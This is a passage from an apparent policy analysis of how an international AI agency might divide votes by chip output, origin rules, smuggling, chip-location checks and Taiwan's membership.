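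A chip can be fabricated in one year and sold in the next. Epoch AI estimates that fabrication takes place about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and packaging about 8 weeks before. Dies fabricated in October 2025 would therefore reach customers in early 2026, so they would count toward 2025 output if measured by wafers but 2026 output if measured by sales.

Customs officers need a single country of origin for each chip, and China uses the country where the wafer was fabricated. *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025) reports that in April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, the China Semiconductor Industry Association told its members to declare the location of the fabrication plant as the origin of both packaged and unpackaged chips. Under the rule, goods acquire a new origin when processing changes their four-digit tariff code. Fabrication changes the origin because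 blank wafers and integrated circuits have different codes, but packaging does not because bare and packaged circuits share a code.

By that test, a typical Blackwell chip counts as Taiwanese. If TSMC fabricated the same dies in Arizona and packaged them in Taiwan, the chip would count as American.

According to Geopolitechs' *The Impact of the Tariff War on China’s Semiconductor Market*, some observers had wondered whether companies could avoid the tariffs by partly assembling chips in a third country. The notice prevented this. Chen, in *China amends ‘place of origin’ in boost to local semiconductor manufacturers*, reported that the notice would probably help Chinese foundries, which fabricate chips to other companies' designs. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also defined manufacture as wafer fabrication in a study of older types of chip, so the two governments'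 definitions partly agree.

Servers and chips have separate tariff codes, so once a plant in Mexico has installed a Blackwell chip in a server, customs records may show only a Mexican computer.

### Five ways to count

An agency could measure output by the sales of companies headquartered in each country, fabrication capacity by location, customs exports, value added, or the computing power of the AI chips made. Exports and value added can differ greatly for a single chip. In an invented example that ignores all other parts and materials, a South Korean firm sells the memory for 3,000 dollars, TSMC charges 3,000 for fabrication and packaging, Nvidia sells the chip for 30,000, and a Mexican plant charges 1,000 to install it. If Taiwanese customs records Nvidia's selling price, Taiwan's exports are 30,000 dollars, but its value added is only 3,000.

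| Country | Work done there | Recorded exports | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Memory | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Taiwan | Fabrication and packaging | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| United States | Design | $0 | $24,000 |
| Mexico | Server assembly | $31,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | | $64,000 | $31,000 |

Exports add up to more than twice the value of the product because the memory crosses three borders and the finished chip crosses two. The United States exports nothing, although Nvidia earns most of the money. Real customs data have the further weakness that they do not separate out AI chips. World Trade Atlas puts world exports of integrated circuits at 967.6 billion dollars in 2024, under trade codes that cover processors and memory of every kind.

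Value added avoids the double counting. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Global share of value added for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) defines it as output minus the cost of energy, materials and services bought from others. But the series also covers other electronic components and circuit boards. A statistician would have to decide whether a company without factories counts as a manufacturer. If it doesn't, the 24,000 dollars in the example disappears from the American total. If it does, Nvidia might be able to shift much of that amount to another country's total by transferring its design rights to a subsidiary there.

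Sales by country of headquarters are easier to find in company accounts, but a company can move its legal home. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, moved from Singapore to the United States in 2018.

Fabrication capacity, the number of wafers a plant can process in a month, doesn't depend on prices or corporate structure. However, it includes capacity that may be idle, and it doesn't distinguish plants that make phone processors from those that make AI chips. Computing power is the only one of the five measures that focuses on AI chips and accounts for their performance.

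The next table gives recent shares. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists monthly capacity for advanced logic chips (processors with features smaller than 20 nanometres) as 1.55 million wafers for Taiwan, 0.84 million for the United States and 0.39 million for China. The percentages below assume a world total of about 3.46 million, based on the OECD's count of 48 plants averaging 72,000 wafers each. The figures for foundries and chip revenue come from Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026), and those for the final location of chips from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

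| Measure | Date | Share of world total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic capacity, by location | September 2025 | Taiwan 45%, United States 24%, China 11% | OECD |
| Foundry capacity, by location | 2026 report | China over 26% | Yole Group |
| Chip revenue | 2026 report | China about 6% | Yole Group |
| AI computing power, by designer | End of 2025 | Nvidia over 66% | Epoch AI |
| Number of AI chips, by designer | 2025 | Huawei about 6% | Epoch AI |
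| AI computing power, by final location | Since 2022 | United States 72%, China about 10% | Epoch AI |

Even the word "advanced" needs a definition. Epoch AI says that TSMC controls about 90 per cent of advanced fabrication, twice Taiwan's share in the table. The OECD's category is probably wider, since its 20-nanometre limit includes many processors that are a few generations old, from companies such as Intel.

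### The coffee formula applied to chips

Leaving aside whether Taiwan could join, suppose that Taiwan, the United States and China are the only members of a category with 1,000 votes. As under the 2007 coffee agreement, each member gets five basic votes, the other 985 are divided according to members' shares of the group's output, and no member may hold more than 666.

By the OECD's figures for advanced logic capacity, Taiwan has 55.8 per cent of the group's total, the United States 30.2 and China 14.0. The second measure is the computing power of AI chips, credited to the country of the company that designed them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Google, Amazon and AMD are also American, so the example gives the United States 97 per cent, China 3 and Taiwan zero.

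| Member | Votes by advanced logic capacity | Votes by AI chip design, no cap | Votes by AI chip design, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 554 | 5 | 5 |
| United States | 303 | 960 | 666 |
| China | 143 | 35 | 329 |

No member reaches the cap in the first column, where Taiwan has a majority of the votes. When design is the measure, Taiwan has only its basic votes. The 2022 coffee treaty also changes the measure by adding value to volume, but in the earlier example this change gave Colombia only 11 more votes.

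Under the cap, China gets 329 votes for 3 per cent of the output. The United States gives up 294 votes, and Taiwan gets none of them because it has no share. China would still have 329 votes if its share were 1 per cent or 30 per cent. But if statisticians credited Taiwanese companies with 1 per cent of the computing power and lowered the American share to 96 per cent, Taiwan would have 86 votes and China 248.

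Vote shares also depend on which kinds of chip are counted. Analog chips, which process continuous signals such as sound or voltage, are semiconductors, but few people would call them AI chips. Under the OECD's figures for analog capacity, China would have 475 votes, Taiwan 275 and the United States 250. A treaty that mentioned only "semiconductor output" would leave all three results open to argument.

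### Few plants, private records

The evidence for a count of wafers could be much better than it ever was for coffee. Millions of farmers grow coffee, whereas the OECD counts 48 plants that can make advanced logic chips, and nearly all of them make nothing else. Auditors could visit every plant. These plants are also too large to hide and keep detailed production records.

Governments and researchers mostly don't have those records. The OECD had to combine commercial datasets with its own research, and it still had no chip type for 375 plants. Plants that make older chips often make several kinds, and the OECD counts a plant's whole capacity under each kind. A plant with a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month that makes both analog chips and specialised memory therefore adds 40,000 to both totals. The OECD concluded that policymakers need better and more detailed data.

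Counts of AI chips are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its estimates on company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. Most of its 90 per cent ranges run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. If the central estimate for one member of the three-country group were 20 per cent of the group's total, and the other two members' figures were exact, its votes could range from about 146 to 274. By comparison, smuggling 1 per cent of the coffee trade across a border moved eight or nine votes in the earlier example. Audited production figures would remove most of the uncertainty, but chipmakers and their customers would have to disclose orders they normally keep secret.

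Smuggling has little effect on a count made at the plant, because chips are recorded there before anyone diverts them, but it distorts figures for exports and for the chips each country has. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 is about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI based this on two estimates, one of how many chips left legitimate supply chains and one of how many dealers resold in China. The two should match, since every smuggled chip goes through both stages, and their ranges overlapped substantially.

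Some of this traffic appears in trade records. China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, though shipments through a third country can also cause such a gap. C4ADS, a research group, searched six months of government records for diverted chips. It counted only the chips named in the documents and said its total was almost certainly too low (C4ADS, 2026).

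### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act had been one of three bills under consideration. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

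The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows several methods of checking where chips are. Inspectors can visit the buyer's site, or an American company that controls the chips can certify that it still has them all. The chip can also answer a signal from a trusted server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could thus confirm that a chip was not in Shanghai.

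In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that he had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. The dispute is therefore partly about cost and willingness.

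A simpler weakness of inspections is that a smuggler who knows the date can move the evidence beforehand. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random.

Even if the checks worked well, they would not produce a worldwide count of chips. The bill covers chips that leave the United States or move between or within foreign countries. It does not cover chips installed in America, where most AI computing power ends up, or those that Huawei makes for the Chinese market. The results would also go to the American government, whereas coffee certificates went to an international organisation.

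### Conversion factors

Counting every chip as one unit would be a poor measure of output. Nvidia's 2022 H100 cost six times as much as its 2016 P100 and did 17 times as much computation per dollar, so one H100 does about a hundred times as much computation as one P100.

Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100s. In Epoch AI's table for early 2022, 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100 chips count as 46,554 H100s, or about 0.32 each. One TPUv7 therefore counts as much as about seven A100s.

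Cocoa's conversion factors are fairly stable because the amount of butter in a bean hardly changes. A chip's factor comes from its specification sheet, but the chip's performance in use can be quite different, depending largely on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured with an index that includes both, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A country whose companies made chips with plenty of fast memory would gain votes if the agency switched from counting 8-bit operations to using the index.

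Conversion factors are still better than counting chips. But an agency would have to revise them with each generation of chips, and members would know before agreeing to a revision whether it would give them more votes.

### Averaging over several years

Coffee's four-year average would mostly reflect the latest year if applied to chips, because chip output grows so quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, if output is 1 in the first year, it is 2.5 in the second, 6.25 in the third and 15.6 in the fourth. The fourth year then accounts for 62 per cent of the total, compared with 25 per cent for a commodity with steady trade.

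The table applies three methods to a country that made no AI chips for three years and 20 per cent of the world's output in the fourth.

| Method | Country's share |
|---|---|
| Latest year only | 20% |
| Four years' output added together | 12% |
| Average of the four yearly shares | 5% |

Adding the years' output together, which is equivalent to the coffee method, would smooth chip votes only a little because the latest year dominates the total. Averaging the yearly shares would smooth votes more, but only by giving a year with very little output the same weight as one with fifteen times as much.

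Either method would use old figures if the agency kept the coffee agreement's timetable, under which votes for 2025/26 were based on figures from 2021 to 2024. When output grows 2.5-fold a year, each year's output is about one and a half times the previous four years' combined, so the votes would not reflect most of the AI computing power made since 2021. Quarterly production reports and a one-year period would suit chips better, though a country could then lose votes because its main designer was between two generations of chip.

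### Counting installed chips

An agency could instead count the chips each country has in use, much as the timber treaties count standing forest. That would reduce the effect of one unusual year, but the agency would need a rule for removing old chips from the count. Epoch AI's totals include retired chips. It found that developers typically published the last leading model trained on a given chip design about four years after the chip's release, and many chips remain useful for other work after that. Because output is growing so fast, older chips make up a small part of the total, so a rough rule would cause little error.

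Finding the chips would be harder. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and little information is available. To get votes for smuggled chips, a government would also have to admit having them, and it might prefer fewer votes.

Counting installed capacity would also shift votes away from countries that make chips. Taiwan fabricates most of the world's AI chips but exports nearly all of them, so it would lose most of its votes. Ownership is another problem because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If one of them fills a data centre in Malaysia with chips from Taiwan, the agency would have to decide whether to count the chips for Malaysia or for the owner's home country.

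## Exporters, importers and outsiders in the chip trade

No published proposal for an international AI agency appears to divide votes by semiconductor output. Some would instead favor chip-making countries through membership or vetoes. A chip council modeled on commodity agreements is therefore hypothetical, and its founders would have trouble even deciding which countries were exporters.

### How the proposed agencies would vote

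According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international plans to govern computing power are conceptual or in early negotiation. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA does not weight votes by output, but its statute reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of nuclear raw materials. An AI agency could likewise reserve seats for leading chipmaking countries while giving every board member one vote.

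*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt work on AI that far surpasses humans. The United States and China would form its Executive Council and decide by consensus. Other countries with "specific leverage over AI development", possibly including the Netherlands or South Korea, might join the council later. Each new member would gain a full veto, regardless of how many chips it made.

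*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note from Forethought, proposes allocating votes by equity in a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly all economically useful work. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

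Four of the founders, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are on the list because the chip supply chain depends on them. If all four refused, only five founders would remain, so the four could block a major decision with less than 15 per cent of the votes. That power would come from the head count, and making more chips would not increase it.

Governments have agreed to create one new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Magliveras (2026), its council will seek consensus and, if that fails, decide by two thirds of the members present and voting. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members. With 37 members, a quorum would be 25, and if only those 25 voted, 17 votes would carry a decision.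 Contributions will be based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, not on trade in chips.

A council based on the chip trade would also admit members on an unusual basis. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) classified fifteen AI governance bodies and instruments by their entry rules. Four were open to any state, and ten were regional, club-like or restricted to countries with shared values. Only the OECD's AI principles selected members by capability.

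### Sorting seven countries

The table applies the usual commodity test, whether exports exceed imports, to seven countries. It includes the United Arab Emirates as a large buyer with no major fabrication plants. The entries are inferences from where companies make and install chips, and those marked as close could change with the year or the choice of tariff codes.

| Country | Finished AI chips | All integrated circuits | What the test misses |
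|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Exporter | Exporter | Its reliance on foreign designs and machines |
| South Korea | Probably importer | Exporter | Its memory inside other countries' AI chips |
| United States | Importer | Close | Its companies design most AI chips |
| Japan | Importer | Close | Its production equipment and materials |
| Netherlands | Importer | Close, with much transit trade | ASML's lithography machines |
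| China | Importer | Importer | AI chips it makes for use at home |
| United Arab Emirates | Importer | Importer | Little |

If the council counted only finished AI chips, Taiwan would be the only exporter among the seven. It would hold all 1,000 exporter votes whatever formula the treaty used, and no cap on a single member's votes could work. The United States and China would vote as importers alongside the Emirates, although American companies control the designs and China is trying to build a rival industry.

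When Nvidia ships chips directly from Taiwan to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, they do not appear in American export figures. Yet the American government may decide whether the sale can happen, because its export rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology. The Netherlands has similar influence through ASML, but it would get no votes for exporting ASML's lithography machines because they are not chips.

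The council could count equipment as well, which would probably move the Netherlands and Japan to the exporters' side. It would then need a conversion factor between a machine and the chips it will help make over many years. It would also credit the same output twice, once to the Netherlands for the machine and again to Taiwan for the chips.

Another remedy is the 2026 cocoa treaty's option for a net importer to join the exporters if it produces enough itself. A similar rule for AI chips would not help the United States unless design counted as production. It might help China, which could join the exporters even if it exported no chips, provided that foreign controls cut its imports below the output of Huawei and its other chipmakers.

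### Votes that depend on another country's licences

Export controls would also change how votes are divided among importers. In the following invented example, five importers each have five basic votes, with a cap of 400. The United States then halves the number of chips China may buy, and everyone else's imports stay the same.

| Importer | Imports before | Votes before | Imports after | Votes after |
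|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 | 400 | 80 | 400 |
| China | 8 | 237 | 4 | 150 |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | 150 | 5 | 186 |
| Japan | 5 | 150 | 5 | 186 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 63 | 2 | 78 |

China loses 87 votes because of a decision in Washington. Coffee quotas also affected later votes, but changing them normally took two thirds of the exporters' votes and two thirds of the importers' votes. In a chip agreement, one member could change another's votes by granting or refusing a licence. In July 2026 the United States relaxed its AI chip curbs for the Emirates, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Under an import-based formula, such a change would increase the Emirates' votes along with its chip imports.

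Votes based on output would depend less on licensing decisions, though controls on lithography machines would still hold back a country's production over several years. A treaty could also freeze the shares for a fixed period. Governments did this with basic quotas in the 1962 coffee agreement, but the formula soon went out of date.

### A seat for Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as a province, and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. Commodity treaties generally admit governments and intergovernmental organisations such as the European Union. Taiwan has its own government, but it could join only if the other members accepted its signature.

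Some international bodies have avoided the question of statehood by admitting other kinds of member:

| Body | Who can take part | Taiwan's position |
|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization | States and separate customs territories | Full member since 2002 |
| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation | "Economies" | Member, as Chinese Taipei |
| Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission | States and "fishing entities" | Takes part in decisions, as Chinese Taipei |
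| WAICO | States; observers may also be intergovernmental organisations | Not a member |

The World Trade Organization's "customs territory" wording fits a chip council best, because a customs territory controls its own external trade and keeps the trade statistics that the voting formula needs. China, also a member of the organization, has accepted this wording before, but it might refuse to do so for an agency that inspected data centres and dealt with military technology.

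In an older precedent from commodity agreements, Papua New Guinea had its own cocoa vote while under Australian administration. This would not suit Taiwan, because if China had to sign on its behalf, as Australia did for Papua New Guinea, Taiwan would have to concede the sovereignty dispute to vote.

Forethought proposes inviting Taiwan to invest in its project as an economic area, under the name "Chinese Taipei", but leaves it off the list of founders to make Chinese participation more likely. Taiwan, the main maker of AI chips, would therefore have no part in the veto that Germany and the Netherlands would share as founders.

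Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the supply of chips, AI and critical minerals, has used a less formal arrangement for Taiwan. Taiwan had guest status at the launch in December 2025, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the initiative had 24 signatories by the summit in June 2026, and that Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate joint statement. This works for a non-binding declaration, but a treaty that assigned votes and dues would need to settle whether Taiwan had accepted its obligations.

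An AI agency could send inspectors to Taiwan without giving it a vote. Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA in the early 1970s, but the agency has continued to apply nuclear safeguards there under arrangements that involve the United States. A similar agreement could give an AI agency access to TSMC's production records, but Taiwan would have to accept rules it had no vote on.

Leaving Taiwan out would also distort the count. The next table uses the three-member group from the previous section, with votes based on advanced logic capacity and a cap of 666.

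| | With Taiwan | Without Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's votes | 554 | None |
| United States' votes | 303 | 666 |
| China's votes | 143 | 334 |
| Members' share of world capacity | 80% | 36% |

Leaving Taiwan out raises the remaining members' votes but reduces their control of supply, as happened in tin when large producers stayed out. It also gives China exactly the 334 votes it needs to block a two-thirds decision, so China would have a reason unrelated to sovereignty to keep Taiwan out.

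### Higher prices, security and safety

Coffee exporters wanted less coffee on the market so that each bag would sell for more. Governments restrict chip exports mainly to keep advanced computing from rivals, even when their own companies lose sales. An exporter that approved a coffee quota could expect a higher price for the coffee it still sold, whereas Nvidia earns nothing from the buyers it is barred from supplying.

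Supply alliances aim instead to give their members dependable supplies. The *Pax Silica Declaration* refers to shared prosperity and economic security, and Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, spoke of winning the AI race in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*. In November 2026 the United States, India and eight other countries signed a further declaration, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Neither this declaration nor the Chip Security Act, the chip-tracking bill before Congress, limits total output.

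WAICO has different purposes, which include wider access to AI, training for countries that lack expertise and a platform to match suppliers with users. Most of its members would like to buy more chips, so a council that represented them would have little reason to restrict supply.

A safety agency might have to restrict how countries use chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². It also forbids anyone to keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Such limits would probably reduce demand for AI chips and lower their price. Chip exporters that voted for them would earn less, whereas coffee exporters could raise their earnings by voting for quotas. Weighting votes by output would give the most influence to the countries that could lose the most sales.

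Members could still bargain over a computing limit as the tin council bargained over a price range. A deadlock in the tin council kept the old price range in force, but an unchanged computing limit would become weaker over time, because better methods let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations. If methods doubled in efficiency every year, a training run at the old limit would achieve after three years what once took eight times as much computation. Members that wanted looser rules could therefore get that effect by refusing to change the limit.

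The draft treaty partly deals with this by letting the director of its technical body tighten a limit at once if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, so either the United States or China could restore the weaker limit by withholding consent.

### People outside the chip trade

Giving buyers half the votes in commodity agreements protected consumers from a cartel because the buyers paid the higher prices. But the largest buyers of AI chips use them to build the systems that an agency would be trying to make safe, so giving these buyers half the votes would not give half to the people exposed to the risks. A country with hardly any AI chips could still suffer from a cyberattack or an engineered disease, and every country would be at risk if AI escaped human control.

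António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said at WAICO's launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also calls for countries at different stages of development to have a substantive part in setting agendas and negotiating rules. A seat with five votes out of 1,000 would not meet that standard.

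The commodity formula works badly with nearly universal membership. If 190 importers each received five basic votes, they would use up 950 of the 1,000 votes, leaving only 50 to allocate by trade. Older coffee and tin treaties avoided this by limiting basic votes to 150 in total, but with 190 members each would get less than one.

Importers could instead receive one basic vote each, with the other 810 votes allocated in proportion to computing power. A UN scientific panel found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. On those figures, the United States would have about 609 votes and China about 122. The other 188 countries would share the remaining 269, fewer than the 334 needed to block a two-thirds decision.

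A separate category for countries that neither make nor buy many chips would give them a veto without changing the formula for exporters and importers. It would also make agreement harder, since a proposal would need three majorities instead of two. Forethought proposes a smaller correction, which reserves a tenth of the equity for countries in good standing and divides half of that by population. India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would get about 0.9 per cent of the total equity. This would mainly entitle it to profits rather than control, because only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the project's board.

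WAICO's equal votes treat small countries better, but they do not give members power over chipmaking countries outside the organization. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are all missing from its list of members.

### Why both sides might still be needed

A chip agreement could cover most of the supply with only a few signatories. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* (If Anyone Builds It) estimates that only two or three plants probably support the TSMC process used for most AI chips. By contrast, the coffee negotiators of 1962 had to divide quotas among 36 countries. Members of the tin agreement also faced competition from new mines in Brazil, but a new producer of advanced chips would need ASML's machines. China is more likely than most countries to build an independent chip industry, so an agreement without it would be much weaker.

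The main suppliers and buyers also depend on one another. Forethought suggests that supply-chain countries could threaten to withhold chips or lithography machines from the United States if it tried to build advanced AI alone. The United States could respond by withholding designs and access to its market. Because chip output is growing fast, a buyer cut off from new chips would soon fall behind, even though its old chips still worked.

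That dependence may not last. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes the supply chain as splitting into one system led by the United States and its allies and another led by China, because each wants to rely less on the other. Regions such as Europe and Southeast Asia are also investing in their own chip industries. A voting formula based on today's trade could therefore give lasting votes to countries whose bargaining power was shrinking.

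Enforcement is the best reason for a two-sided council. Under the coffee agreements, importing countries checked that exporters obeyed their quotas. Under a chip agreement, much of the checking would be of importers. Producers could report how many chips they made and where they sent them, but only the buyer's government could let inspectors see how the chips were being used. Pax Silica plans a small part of such a system. Tanner and colleagues describe a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities that would verify the origin of semiconductors and speed their shipment. The pilot is meant to help trade among partners, so a treaty would have to add the power to refuse shipments.

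Mutual enforcement is a reason to give makers and buyers a veto each, but it does not require votes in proportion to output. So few countries are important in the chip trade that governments could negotiate those vetoes directly, as with the American-Chinese council in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A voting formula becomes more useful as membership grows and members need a rule for dividing influence and costs.

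As of late 2026, the two sides share no council where they could bargain. China is not in Pax Silica, which includes the United States and most of the important suppliers. It belongs to WAICO, but none of those suppliers do. Kazakhstan was the only country in both groups, according to membership lists published in mid-2026. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July 2026, but it is a forum for discussion that does not make binding rules, and Taiwan is not a UN member.
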